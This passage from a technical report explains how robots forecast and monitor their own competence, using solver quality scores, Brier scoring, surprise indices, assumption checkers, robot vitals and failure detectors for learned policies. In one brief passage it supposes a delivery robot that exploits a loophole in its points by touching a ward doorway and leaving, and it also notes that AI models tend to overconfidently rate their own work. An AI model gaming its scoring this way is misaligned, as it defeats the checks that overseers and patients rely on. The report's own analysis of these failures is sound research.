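3. For a new task, the robot simulates its own plan and compares the results with the surrogate's prediction.

The comparison depends partly on the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two distributions of results are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Israelsen and colleagues also take into account the gap between the average results, relative to the range of results across the practice tasks, because the distance can be large even when the difference is too small to matter. For example, if the trusted planner always takes seven minutes and the robot's planner always takes two seconds longer, the distance is 1, but the delay makes no practical difference to the hospital. The final score runs from 0 to 2. A score of 1 means that the planners are equally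 good, and a higher score means that the robot's planner is better.

They tested the measure on the doughnut truck, using planners that looked different numbers of moves ahead. On a map with 13 intersections, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead scored about as well as a trusted planner that looked nine ahead. On a map with 45 intersections, planners that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead. So a planner that is good enough for one building may be inadequate for a larger one, and a nurse could hardly guess this from watching the robot. But looking further ahead did not always help. On the larger map, a planner that looked one move ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 ahead, probably because those planners could detect the gang but not find a way past it, so they hesitated and lost points.

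The surrogate can introduce error. Israelsen and colleagues trained theirs on 341 random road networks. It predicts results from only two features, the number of intersections and the chance that the truck goes in the intended direction. It does not use the distance to the destination, which they acknowledge is probably relevant. The training networks had at most 35 intersections, so predicting results for the map with 45 would have meant extrapolating. For that map, they simulated the trusted planner directly.

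The score also depends on which trusted planner is used as the reference. The 2018 paper allows the reference to be optimal or abysmal. A score of 1 against an abysmal reference means only that the robot's planner is no worse than that reference.

### How one factor can undermine another

Israelsen and colleagues give an example of two factors interacting. On a road map with several escape routes, the truck's outcome assessment was favourable when the planner had enough time to finish. When the planner stopped too early, every simulated run scored below zero and the assessment fell to −1. This assessment was correct, since the truck would have failed with that plan. But a supervisor who saw only the −1 might conclude that the roads were impassable and cancel the delivery, when a few more minutes of planning would have been enough.

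A poor planner can lower the outcome assessment, but a low outcome assessment does not make solver quality less trustworthy, because a hard delivery can get a low score even with a perfect planner.

A faulty world model is worse because it affects both calculations. Suppose the model leaves out Sunday's visitors. The robot's planner and the trusted planner will both choose the main corridor, so solver quality will be close to 1. Simulations of that route will show punctual arrivals, so outcome assessment will also be high. A misunderstood instruction can do similar harm. If the nurse asks for Ward 9 and the robot records Ward 6, it may produce an excellent forecast for a trip to Ward 6.

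This makes it hard to combine the factors into one score. Israelsen and colleagues suggest either listing them all or reporting the lowest. Reporting the lowest is sensible, because a serious fault in one factor can ruin the delivery however good the others are, but the factors would first have to be on matching scales. Solver quality of 0.9 means that the planner is nearly as good as the trusted one, while outcome assessment of 0.95 is close to its maximum. Reporting the lower number would single out the planner for no good reason. Some factors also have no working measure yet, so the worst problem may be in a factor that has no score.

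### Testing whether the forecasts are right

A robot may forecast success because it is good at the task or because its world model is wrong, so someone has to compare its forecasts with results. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of success and o is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. A robot that succeeds in six runs out of ten scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33, if it always forecasts 0.9, and 0.24 if it always forecasts 0.6.

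When the true chance of success is p, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the error in the forecast, and it is zero only when f equals p. A robot therefore gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability, and both exaggeration and excessive caution make that score worse. The second term is due to luck and does not depend on the forecast.

The Brier score also improves when forecasts separate good conditions from bad ones. The earlier robot arrives on time on 98% of night runs and 72% of runs in visiting hours. Forecasting 85% for every run scores 0.128, while forecasting each period's own rate scores 0.111.

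However, the Brier score measures how good the forecasts are, not how well the robot performs. A robot that fails on every run and always forecasts a zero chance of success gets a perfect score of 0. Its forecasts are useful, since a nurse who reads them will know not to send it, but a hospital that chose a robot by Brier score alone could buy one that always fails.

The score is meant for probabilities, but the standard index measures something else. In the example with 80 punctual runs, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16. If a tester treats the index of 0.57 as a probability, the score rises to 0.21 and the robot looks badly underconfident, even though the index is correct. Testers can avoid this problem by scoring the version of the index that counts only success and failure.

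Forecasting accuracy is only one of the qualities a tester might want. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a research programme on machines that assess their own competence. When DARPA (2019) announced the programme, one illustration was a rider who uses such information to decide which vehicle to take. The programme's page, DARPA's *CAML*, describes the aim as systems that know what they have learned, under which conditions they learned it and where it applies, and lists the work as complete. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the programme asked research teams for measures of four qualities:

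- **Coverage:** whether the assessment includes everything that affects competency. A forecast that ignores the lifts lacks coverage.
- **Correctness:** whether it gets the effect of each influence right. A robot may take account of visitors but assume that they slow it down by ten seconds when the true delay is three minutes.
- **Fidelity:** whether the predicted level of competency is accurate. This is what the Brier score helps to test.
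- **Reliability:** whether the robot maintains the level it has reported. A robot that forecasts 90% and achieves it in March may achieve only 75% in June, once its wheels have worn.

Fidelity is the easiest of these to test, but testing it still takes time. A hospital needs about 61 runs with a forecast of 80% to check, to within ten percentage points, that such runs succeed 80% of the time. Coverage may be impossible to establish fully, because a tester would need a complete list of everything that could delay the robot. Israelsen and colleagues concede that a robot can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

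Their evidence for FaMSeC is limited in the same way. They simulated one delivery on each of the 341 road networks and found more successes where outcome assessment and solver quality were both high. A few deliveries succeeded despite low scores, as some would by luck. The result supports the calculations, but it cannot show how well the scores would predict deliveries on real roads, because the deliveries took place in the same simulated world that produced the scores.

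### A confident forecast from a faulty model

Suppose engineers build a robot's world model from night runs. On a Sunday afternoon, the robot forecasts a 98% chance of arriving on time, when the true chance is 72%. Running more simulations will not correct the forecast. With 10,000 simulations, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.3 percentage points, but the estimate stays around 98%. A display reading "98% ± 0.3%" would look more trustworthy than one based on ten simulations, but would be no more accurate.

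Conlon and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of error. They gave a simulated robot 60 seconds to drive to a goal along a route that crossed difficult ground and was then blocked by a wall. The robot's world model contained neither obstacle, and the robot could not plan a way round them. Its initial forecast gave quite high confidence of success, although the robot had no chance of reaching the goal. About 40 seconds into the drive, the robot detected the wall, and the confidence in its updated forecast fell almost to zero. The forecasting method was therefore working, but its simulation before departure had left out the wall.

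Planning can make errors in a robot's world model worse. A planner picks the route that the model predicts will be fastest, so it is more likely to pick a route if the model underestimates the delay there. A model that is right on average across all the corridors could therefore still be too optimistic about the one the robot takes.

General-purpose AI models have also tended to be overconfident when assessing their own work. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, tested eight models that process both images and text on simulated household tasks. Before starting, each model forecast which requirements of the task it would meet and gave a probability that this forecast was exactly right. It made further judgements during and after the task. The experimenters sometimes made actions fail or moved objects, so a model could not safely assume that its plan had worked. Overconfidence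 was common across the different kinds of judgement. The stated confidence still helped to distinguish right judgements from wrong ones, so a user could have learned something from it even though the numbers were often too high.

Israelsen and colleagues compare an overconfident robot to people who do a job badly and rate themselves highly, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. FaMSeC has two safeguards against overconfidence. Low model quality can cast doubt on a high outcome assessment, and a person sets the competency standard, so the robot cannot lower it. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards are limited, because most of the data still come from the robot's own version of the task. The safeguards are weaker still before a first run, since the robot has no observations to check its model against.

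### Who sets the standard

Changing the standard can alter a forecast as much as changing the robot would. In the example with 80 runs a minute early and 20 three minutes late, raising the limit from ten minutes to eleven raises the index from 0.14 to 0.6. With a limit of thirteen minutes, no run is late and the index is 1. A manufacturer that chose thirteen minutes could truthfully advertise complete confidence, even though a nurse who needed the antibiotic within ten minutes would get it late one time in five.

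Israelsen and colleagues leave the choice to an evaluator, who for the doughnut truck could be a dispatcher, a bakery owner, an engineer or a city official. Evaluators want different things. In a hospital, a manager may care about the average delivery, a pharmacist about drugs that spoil and a nurse about one patient. Israelsen and colleagues expect that making sure evaluators are knowledgeable and unbiased could take a lot of work. The nurse knows best how urgent a delivery is, but may not know what a robot can realistically do.

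One remedy is to report results for several standards, which Israelsen and colleagues call a confidence profile. This requires no extra simulations, because the robot can use the same 100 arrival times to calculate the result for each standard. In the example, the robot has an 80% chance of arriving within ten minutes and, according to its model, is certain to arrive within thirteen. The nurse can then choose the limit that suits the delivery.

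The index has other settings that the user never sees. The general version is (UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ)/(UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ), where k controls how steeply the score changes near zero. With the same robot, simulations and ten-minute limit, the example scores 0.14 when k = 1, 0.41 when k = 3 and 0.62 when k = 5. On Conlon and colleagues' scale, those scores are "fair", "good" and "very good". A designer might have legitimate reasons to prefer a steeper curve, such as making small differences easier to see. But a manufacturer that wants hospitals to use its robots more has a reason to prefer whichever setting gives the most encouraging label.

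A robot may also exploit a badly chosen standard without anyone intending it. If the standard uses the same points as the planner, a policy that finds a loophole in the points will also get a high outcome assessment. For example, a delivery robot that earns its points on reaching the ward's doorway could learn to touch the doorway and leave at once. Its forecast would be excellent because every simulated run earns full points. A standard based on something the nurse cares about, such as whether someone has the drug in hand within ten minutes, would expose the fault.

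Plain counts leave less room for such choices. In the study *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants read a forecast that a robot would put a drink can in a basket "3/5 times, or 60% of the time" and might drop it. They also read that the robot had succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at a similar task. The hospital robot's screen could likewise show that the robot arrived within ten minutes in 80 of 100 simulated runs and was about three minutes late in the rest. A hospital can check both figures against its own log more easily than it can check the word "fair".

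## Checks while the robot is working

A forecast that 80 runs in 100 will be on time is based on the conditions in the robot's world model when it sets out. If a bed is blocking the corridor four minutes later, the nurse's screen will still show 80. Conlon and colleagues explain that forecasts can become outdated because the surroundings or the task change, other people and machines get in the way, or the robot wears out or breaks. A runtime monitor, which checks for signs of trouble while the robot is working, can catch some of these changes in time for somebody to act.

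Conlon and colleagues use a check that takes little computation to see whether the task is going as predicted, and repeat the forecast only when it isn't. The simplest monitor would repeat the forecast every second, but one forecast took about 46 seconds in their simulations, so it would be out of date before it was finished.

### Measuring surprise

The method is called Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment, and it reuses the simulations behind the first forecast:

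1. Before the robot leaves, a computer simulates the task several times. It stores the predicted values of a few chosen quantities, such as the robot's position, for each moment of the task. It also calculates the outcome assessment and reports it to the user.
2. Once a second during the task, the computer compares each observed quantity with its prediction and calculates a surprise index.
3. If the lowest index is above a threshold δ, the robot carries on and the old forecast stands.
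4. If the lowest index is below δ, the computer simulates the rest of the task from the robot's present position, including any obstacles the robot has detected on the way. It replaces the stored predictions and reports a new outcome assessment.

The surprise index is the total probability the model assigned to outcomes less likely than the one observed. In symbols, SI(e) is the integral of π(x) over all x for which π(x) < π(e), where e is the observation and π is the predicted probability density. An index near 1 means the observation was about what the model predicted, and an index near 0 means the model assigned almost no probability to outcomes that extreme.

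If the model predicts that the robot will be 10 metres along the corridor, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, a robot at 10.5 metres is 2.5 standard deviations away. Its index, the chance of being at least that far off in either direction, is about 0.012. With a threshold of 0.05, the computer repeats the forecast. A robot at 10.2 metres has an index of 0.32, so the computer doesn't repeat the forecast.

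In this example the robot is ahead of schedule, so the new forecast may well be better than the old one. The index shows when the robot's prospects may have changed, but only the new simulations show whether they have improved or worsened. Unlike programs that learn to recognise bad behaviour, the method doesn't need examples of failure, which a hospital would rather not collect.

Even when the model is right, the index sometimes falls below the threshold by chance. With a threshold of 0.05, this causes a false trigger on 5% of checks of one quantity. With three independent quantities, the chance of at least one false trigger per check is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If all three quantities are checked once a second and the checks are independent, the chance of a false trigger within the first half-minute is about 99%.

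One remedy is to calculate a single index for all the quantities together. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for this index when the predictions are normally distributed. The formula uses ε = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ), where y is the list of observations, μ is the list of predictions and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and how they vary together. The index is the probability that a chi-square variable, with as many degrees of freedom as there are observations, exceeds ε. If the model is right, the index falls below 0.05 on 5% of checks, however many quantities it covers.

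Separate indices are better at detecting a single large fault, such as a jammed wheel, while a joint index is better at detecting several small ones. For example, if one of three independent quantities is 2.5 standard deviations off and the other two are exactly as predicted, the separate index for the first quantity is 0.012, but the joint index is 0.10 and there is no trigger. If all three are 1.8 standard deviations off, the joint index is 0.02, but none of the separate indices falls below 0.05.

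Ratheesh and colleagues also apply the formula to a whole sequence of readings, which helps detect small errors that persist. Ten independent readings that are each 1.5 standard deviations off each have an index of 0.13, but their joint index is 0.013. They tested the method on simulated spacecraft that used a learned policy to choose manoeuvres for holding an unstable orbit. They found that the index could indicate how well a spacecraft was keeping to its orbit.

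### Craters, sandbags and a cardboard box

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) reports the first test of event-triggered reassessment, in simulated deliveries after a disaster. The robot could choose among three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid, where craters damaged it and patches of dust made its movements erratic. One version of the robot chose a destination at random. Another chose the one with the best forecast at the start, and the third did the same but could change destination after a reassessment. Each version made 100 attempts in a fixed environment and 100 in one where the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge.

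In the fixed environment, both versions that used forecasts made significantly more deliveries than the random one, and reassessment made no difference. When the obstacles moved, the version with reassessment did significantly better than both others. In a further test, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared during the task and rose when they disappeared. The test favoured the method because the world model was an exact copy of the simulated world, apart from obstacles the robot had not yet seen, whereas a hospital's model of its lifts will be less accurate.

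Conlon and colleagues later tested the index itself on a small wheeled robot, with 20 simulated and 20 real runs per condition. In the baseline condition, the world model included an area of difficult ground. In the second, the difficult ground was present but missing from the model. In the third, an unexpected obstacle blocked the path. In the real runs, sandbags served as the difficult ground and a cardboard box as the obstacle.

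| Condition | Average index, simulated robot | Average index, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unexpected difficult ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected blocked path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

All the differences between conditions were significant, in simulation and in reality. The index was less sensitive to the sandbags than to the simulated ground, but it still clearly distinguished them from the baseline. The laboratory setup also made the robot's task easier, because a motion-capture system measured its position very accurately and printed tags on the obstacles let its camera identify them.

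The baseline figures are suspiciously high. If a model's predicted spread matched its real errors, the lowest of three independent indices would average about 0.25, not 0.88. The model must have predicted a much wider spread than occurred, probably because Conlon and colleagues set a minimum variance to prevent overconfident predictions. With a standard deviation of one metre, the robot that is half a metre off has an index of 0.62 instead of 0.012, and its index falls below a threshold of 0.05 only when it is almost two metres off. The wider spread makes false triggers far rarer than 14%, but it also means the check misses small deviations.

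The researchers tried seven values of the threshold, δ, from 0 to 1 in the earlier example of a 60-second simulated drive over unmapped rough ground to a wall. At 0 the computer makes only the initial forecast, and at 1 it makes a new one at practically every step. Higher thresholds gave more accurate forecasts (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75) but took more computing time (a correlation of 0.86). The researchers judged a threshold close to zero to be a good compromise.

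The checks could save a lot of time, because each took 0.003 seconds. Sixty checks take about a fifth of a second, while sixty forecasts would take 46 minutes. An initial forecast and one more for each of the two surprises would take a little over two minutes. These experiments did not count forecasting time toward the 60-second limit, but a patient would have to wait during each forecast.

Conlon and colleagues judged the accuracy of each forecast by comparing it with the one the robot would have made by running the full simulation at that moment. The comparison shows that forecasting less often loses little accuracy, but not how often a robot given an 80% chance of arriving on time does so. The experiments with the real robot did not test the threshold or the updated forecasts.

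Ten demonstrations used the whole system with a human supervisor. Someone placed a box in front of the real robot, which stopped. As the robot lagged further behind the stored predictions, the index dropped and triggered a new forecast, and the screen showed "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered the robot remotely round the box, then handed control back. The next forecast was "very good", and the robot finished the trip.

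The demonstrations showed that the parts work together on a real robot, but not that the warning improved anybody's decisions. The supervisor was Nicholas Conlon, who had helped design the method, and there was no comparison with a supervisor who had only the video. Since the robot had already stopped in front of a box, the video alone would probably have been enough. A harder test would include surprises that need no action, such as a robot that is slow but will still be on time. The demonstrations also used a threshold of 0.05, which was not among the seven values in the simulations.

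### When the new forecast is wrong too

A trigger helps only if the new simulations include whatever caused the surprise. Suppose a trip normally takes seven minutes, but after two minutes the robot meets a crowd that halves its speed for the rest of the way, so the whole trip will take twelve. A minute into the crowd, the robot is half a minute behind, which is enough to trigger a new forecast. If the robot can't add the crowd to its world model, the new simulations start from its correct position but use its normal speed, and they predict a total trip of seven and a half minutes. The nurse, who needs the antibiotic within ten minutes, sees a recent forecast that wrongly shows it arriving in time.

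Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the robot can detect and understand obstacles. A laser scanner may measure a concrete block and a cardboard box as the same size, though the robot could drive over only the box. They suggest that the supervisor could supply information the robot's sensors miss. In the hospital, a nurse who knows that visiting hours have just begun could enter this on the screen, but doing so would take up some of the time the robot was supposed to save.

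The designers must also choose the right quantities to monitor, because a robot that checks only its position will not detect a leaking bag of saline.

### Tracking the designers' assumptions

Engineers can check whether the assumptions behind a robot's software still hold, instead of comparing the robot's progress with a simulation. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, call this assumption-alignment tracking. Their simulated robot had to drive through a maze to its charger within a time limit, using an overhead camera. They wrote more than twenty checkers, small programs that each test whether one assumption is true at that moment. These assumptions include that the camera image has little noise, that the robot moves straight when told to, that a path to the charger exists, and that the robot is getting closer to it.

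The robot then uses these reports to predict when it will arrive. It first estimates its total time as if every assumption held. This estimate is the time already elapsed, plus four seconds for each straight segment of the remaining path, plus 1.2 times the remaining distance divided by the robot's top speed. The robot then finds the 15 moments in past runs that most resemble the present one. For each moment, it divides that run's actual total time by the estimate at that moment. Multiplying the current estimate by each of the 15 ratios gives a range of possible arrival times.

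For instance, suppose the hospital robot's basic estimate is eight minutes. It will arrive within ten if the multiplier is 1.25 or less. If 9 of the 15 similar moments had multipliers that low, its chance of being on time is 60%. The actual method gives more weight to closer matches.

Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, interfering with the robot's camera and wheels. The more often assumptions failed, the longer the robot took, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.89. They built the predictor from two mazes and tested it on the other two. It predicted a much lower chance of success for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded, and the difference appeared near the start. A predictor based only on the robot's speed and progress was weak at first, because there was little progress to measure. Combining progress with the checkers worked best overall.

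These results show that assumption tracking does estimate the chance of finishing on time, which contradicts Conlon and colleagues' criticism that it does not predict whether the task will succeed. It needs a record of past runs in which assumptions failed in various ways, whereas their method needs a world model that can simulate the rest of the task.

The checkers also take work. The maze robot's driving software had 1,100 lines of code, and its self-assessment had over 2,700. Not every checker was necessary, since a noisy camera also set off the checkers for consistent maps and expected movements. Checking only the sensors gave good early predictions with much less effort. But some important assumptions had no checker. For example, it was too difficult to verify that the camera was where the designers had put it. Israelsen and colleagues' objection that nobody can list every assumption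 therefore applies even to a simulated robot in a maze.

In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) extended the method to a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks on a table within five minutes. They used 30 runs to build the predictor and 30 to test it, and spoiled the camera's settings in two-thirds of each set. They also used measures of progress, such as the number of blocks moved, to cover assumptions that nobody had thought to check. The predictions again separated successes from failures.

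A nurse who compares the stated probability with a threshold needs that probability to be accurate, not just higher for successes than for failures. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, sorted the predictions into ten bands and compared the average prediction in each band with the share of successes. The average gap was 9.2 percentage points for the simulated robot and 24.4 for the real arm. With an error of 24 points, the forecast could be 84% when the true chance of success is 60%, and the nurse would leave the antibiotic with the robot.

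A standard correction, which fits a curve to past predictions and results, reduced the gaps to 0.7 and 1.8 points. But it could not make the arm's predictions better at telling success from failure. When a successful and an unsuccessful moment were picked at random, the successful one had the higher prediction about 77% of the time, both before and after the correction. The arm's data also contain thousands of moments from far fewer runs, and moments from the same run resemble one another, so they are weaker evidence for the correction than the same number of independent moments would be.

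### Robot vitals

Hospital staff measure patients' pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and call a doctor when the combination is bad, without needing to forecast the outcome. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou, 2022) applies the same idea to mobile robots. The five vitals are the rate at which the robot approaches its goal, sudden jolts, growing disagreement between two estimates of its position, its speed, and noise in its laser scanner. A formula converts each vital into a probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning that something is seriously impairing its performance.

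These probabilities are combined into a single probability p, and the robot's "health" is the sum of p × log p over a period. In simulation, with 15 trials in each of ten conditions that had different amounts of rough ground and scanner noise, average health had a correlation of −0.93 with the time the robot took. In 42 trials with a real robot, the correlation was −0.77. The real robot failed to finish five times, after getting into difficulty on a high-friction mat.

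These correlations show that health falls on bad runs, but both describe completed runs, so they do not show that low health after two minutes predicts a late arrival. In the formula, the value of p × log p is lowest when p is about 0.37 and then rises again, so a robot that is certainly suffering would have the same health as one that certainly isn't. This evidently did little harm in the trials, but a hospital would want a score that keeps falling as things get worse.

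Vitals can also flag normal behaviour as trouble. In Ramesh and colleagues' formula for speed, a robot that has stood still for five seconds has a 98% probability of suffering. That may be reasonable on open ground, but a delivery robot waits for a lift on almost every trip. A monitor based on surprise would not raise an alarm if its world model had predicted the wait. Designers can adjust the vitals for each robot, but this means someone has to choose and tune them. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024), for example, uses a different set, including changes in heading and in the voltage sent to the motors.

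| Monitor | What it can detect | What it needs | Does it forecast the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise index with reassessment | Departures from the predicted values of chosen quantities | A world model that can simulate the rest of the task | Yes, after each trigger |
| Assumption tracking | Failures of assumptions that have a checker, and poor progress | Checkers and varied past runs | Yes, throughout the task |
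| Robot vitals | Present difficulty, such as stalling or jolting | Limits tuned to the robot and its surroundings | No |

Robots that run on learned policies often have neither a simulation of the task nor a list of assumptions, so they need other kinds of detectors.

### A warning the nurse can use

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late. Suppose the hospital robot normally travels at two metres per second, and its predicted position has a standard deviation of 20 metres. If it gets stuck, the index drops below 0.05 after about 20 seconds, when the robot is about 39 metres behind its predicted position. A new forecast takes another 46 seconds. If the nurse then needs four minutes to reach the robot and carry the antibiotic the rest of the way, the robot must get stuck within the first five minutes for the nurse to complete a ten-minute delivery on time.

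A robot has more time to reassess if it monitors something further ahead. In the simulated deliveries after a disaster, the robot compared the numbers of craters and dust patches in view with the numbers it expected, so it could reassess before it reached them. A hospital robot could check the queue at the lift from the far end of the corridor, or get the lift's status over the network before it leaves the pharmacy.

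The nurse also needs to know what to do. A surprise index of 0.01 doesn't help with that, but from "stopped by a bed outside Radiology, 20% chance of arriving on time" the nurse knows where to go and can decide whether it is worth going. Assumption checkers have an advantage here because each one checks for a particular fault, such as a dirty camera that somebody could wipe.

The earlier rule for sending the robot must now also include s, the chance that stepping in would make an otherwise late delivery arrive on time. Stepping in is worthwhile when (1 − p) × s × L is greater than C, where p is now the updated chance of arriving on time and C is the loss from stepping in. With C at ten minutes and L at fifty, as before, a nurse who is certain to deliver on time should step in when p is below 80%. If the warning comes so late that the nurse would succeed only half the time, p must be below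 60%. If s is 20% or less, stepping in is never worthwhile.

A larger share of a monitor's warnings are false when the robot is more dependable. For example, if a monitor warns on 80% of late runs and 10% of punctual ones, about three-quarters of its warnings are correct during visiting hours, when 28% of runs are late. At night, when only 2% of runs are late, 14% of its warnings are correct. A nurse who works nights will soon learn to ignore the warnings, and may go on ignoring them after moving to the day shift.

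Even a false-alarm rate of 10% per run is hard to achieve for a program that checks every second. A ten-minute run has 600 checks, so if they were independent, each could have a false-alarm rate of only about one in 5,700. Successive readings are usually alike, which makes the true requirement less strict, but a program that triggered on 14% of checks would still produce far too many alarms to show to anyone.

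The new forecast can prevent false triggers from disturbing the nurse. If the computer repeats its simulations after a false trigger and the chance of arriving on time is still 95%, it has wasted only some computing time. The screen could show a warning only when the updated chance makes stepping in worthwhile. For this to work, false triggers must be rare enough for the computer to finish one forecast before the next trigger.

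Conlon and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold to suit the mission, with a more sensitive one for a Mars rover than for a robot delivering food in San Francisco. A hospital could set the same robot's warning threshold according to its cargo. If the robot is carrying clean linen, a nurse should step in only when its chance of arriving on time has fallen below the earlier threshold of 17%, even if the nurse is sure to save the delivery.

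## Forecasts and warnings for robots that run on learned policies

Suppose the hospital buys a second robot, whose arm takes bags of saline off the pharmacy shelf. The arm runs on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. It learned mainly by copying recordings of people steering robots. Its makers never wrote down how a bag sags or slides, so they have no simulation to run before the arm moves and no predictions to compare with its progress afterwards.

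A policy's own confidence is a poor warning of failure, because a movement can be typical of the training recordings and still miss its target. Some policies build each movement from a series of tokens, as chatbots build sentences, and calculate a probability for each token. *SAFE* (2025), which develops a failure detector, tested four simple ways of turning those probabilities into a warning. It compared them by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%, and the four methods averaged between 48% and 62%.

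Researchers have tried learning the missing world model, training a separate program to recognise failure, and having the robot ask a person when several actions seem plausible.

### Learning the missing world model

A neural network can learn from recorded experience to predict what will follow from a given state and action. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (2022) uses a probabilistic version, which predicts a spread of possible results. More data can shrink the part of that spread that comes from gaps in what the model has learned, but not the part that comes from chance, such as whether a visitor steps into the corridor. Conlon and colleagues note that the world model can be a neural network whose workings nobody can read, because outcome assessment only compares simulated results with the competency standard.

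*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) applied outcome assessment to a small simulated aircraft. The aircraft had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as possible. Its world model, a network, was trained on 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements, recorded in the Gazebo physics simulator. The network learned to predict the aircraft's state, including its position, speed and battery level, up to ten seconds ahead. In flight, a planner used the network to compare many sequences of actions, carried out the first action of the best sequence, and planned again a second later.

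The planner earns 10 points for each target and loses a hundredth of a point for each second at ground level. A crash would therefore barely change a forecast of its total points. Conlon and colleagues instead forecast three outcomes that a supervisor might care about, using 25 simulated missions in still air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second.

| Outcome | Still air: average (standard deviation) | Wind: average (standard deviation) |
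|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to reach the first target | 17 seconds (4) | 16 seconds (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The assessment showed differences that don't appear in the averages. In still air the aircraft visited three targets practically every time, so its confidence of visiting at least three was "very good". In wind it sometimes visited four and sometimes none, and the assessment gave it an even chance of meeting the same goal.

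The labels still overstate what the simulations support. In still air, confidence of finishing with at least 40% of the battery left was labeled "very good", which is meant to convey high certainty of success. But if the battery levels followed a bell curve with the average and spread in the table, only about 70% of missions would reach that goal.

These results show that the forecasts move in the right direction when the wind picks up, but nobody checked their accuracy against the results of later missions. No real aircraft flew, and no supervisor used the reports. It is also unclear how much the forecasts depend on the learned model. A diagram in the study shows that model generating the 25 missions, but according to the description of the experiment, Gazebo generated them and the learned model only helped choose the actions. If the description is right, the method still needs a hand-built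 simulator, which the pharmacy arm lacks.

Each set of forecasts took about 47 seconds, nearly as long as the mission. A ground robot can stop while a computer repeats the forecast, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air.

Quartey builds the prediction into the policy instead. His method, PACTS, trains each skill to produce its movements and a prediction of their effects, for example that the robot is now holding a book. Software can use these predictions to track progress and replan when a step fails. The predictions cover single steps, not the chance that the whole job will finish on time, but a nurse could understand "the bag is in the drawer" without training.

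### Learning from how past runs ended

Guyer and Dietterich (2022), in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, forecast a task's final result without simulating the rest of the task. They train a statistical model on past runs to predict the result from the present state. The result can be any running total, such as points earned or minutes elapsed. The user chooses an acceptable range, and at each step the software estimates the probability that the final total will fall within it.

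The software then corrects the estimate using past runs it kept out of training. Suppose the model gives a delivery robot a 70% chance of arriving within ten minutes. For each of 99 of these runs, the software finds the time by which the model would have given a 70% chance of arrival. If the robot arrived by that time in only 60 of the 99 runs, the model's estimate is too high, and the software corrects it to (60 + ½)/(99 + 1), or 60.5%.

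Guyer and Dietterich tested the method on a small battle from the video game StarCraft 2 and on a simulated river network where a manager removes invasive trees. For each, they used 2,500 runs for training, 2,500 for the correction and 5,000 for testing. On average, the stated probabilities differed from how often the results fell in range by 1.3 percentage points in the game and 0.4 on the river. These errors are small, but without a test of the uncorrected model it is hard to tell how much the correction contributed. At 20 deliveries a day, a hospital would need 250 days to collect the 5,000 runs for training and correction, and the method assumes the policy stays the same throughout.

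Under a proposed "autonomy contract", the robot works alone but must alert its user if the probability of success falls below an agreed level, such as 99%. This would suit the nurse well. But the mathematical guarantee applies to each moment separately, so if a robot updates its forecast every second, the guarantee does not limit how many runs will include at least one false alert. The guarantee is also an average over all runs, so the forecasts could be too low at night and too high on Sunday afternoons and still satisfy it.

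### Detecting failure from inside the policy

At every step, a vision-language-action model computes thousands of internal numbers, called features, as it turns an image into a movement. *SAFE* first plotted these features and found that, with one policy in simulation, failed runs of quite different tasks ended up in the same region of the plot, which the study calls the "failure zone". In one run, the features entered this zone only after the robot dropped a pot.

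The detector is a small neural network that turns the features into a failure score. People label each training run as a success or a failure, but don't have to mark when the run went wrong. The detector adds less than a thousandth of a second per step. Some rival methods are slower because they have the policy generate several possible movements and measure how much these differ. For the policy π0, generating ten movements took about one and a half times as long as generating one.

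Later detectors differ in the data they need and in what they produce. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It measures how far the features have strayed from those in the policy's training data and checks whether successive plans agree. These policies usually plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. If the new plan contradicts the rest of the old one, the robot may be failing. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to find the moment when a failure begins, which requires labels for individual moments as well as whole runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) aims to predict a failure before it happens and identify its type from a fixed list, so that a person or program can choose a remedy.

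### Setting the alarm

A failure score is useful only once someone has set a threshold for raising an alarm. Several of these detectors set the threshold using conformal prediction, which works for any distribution of scores.

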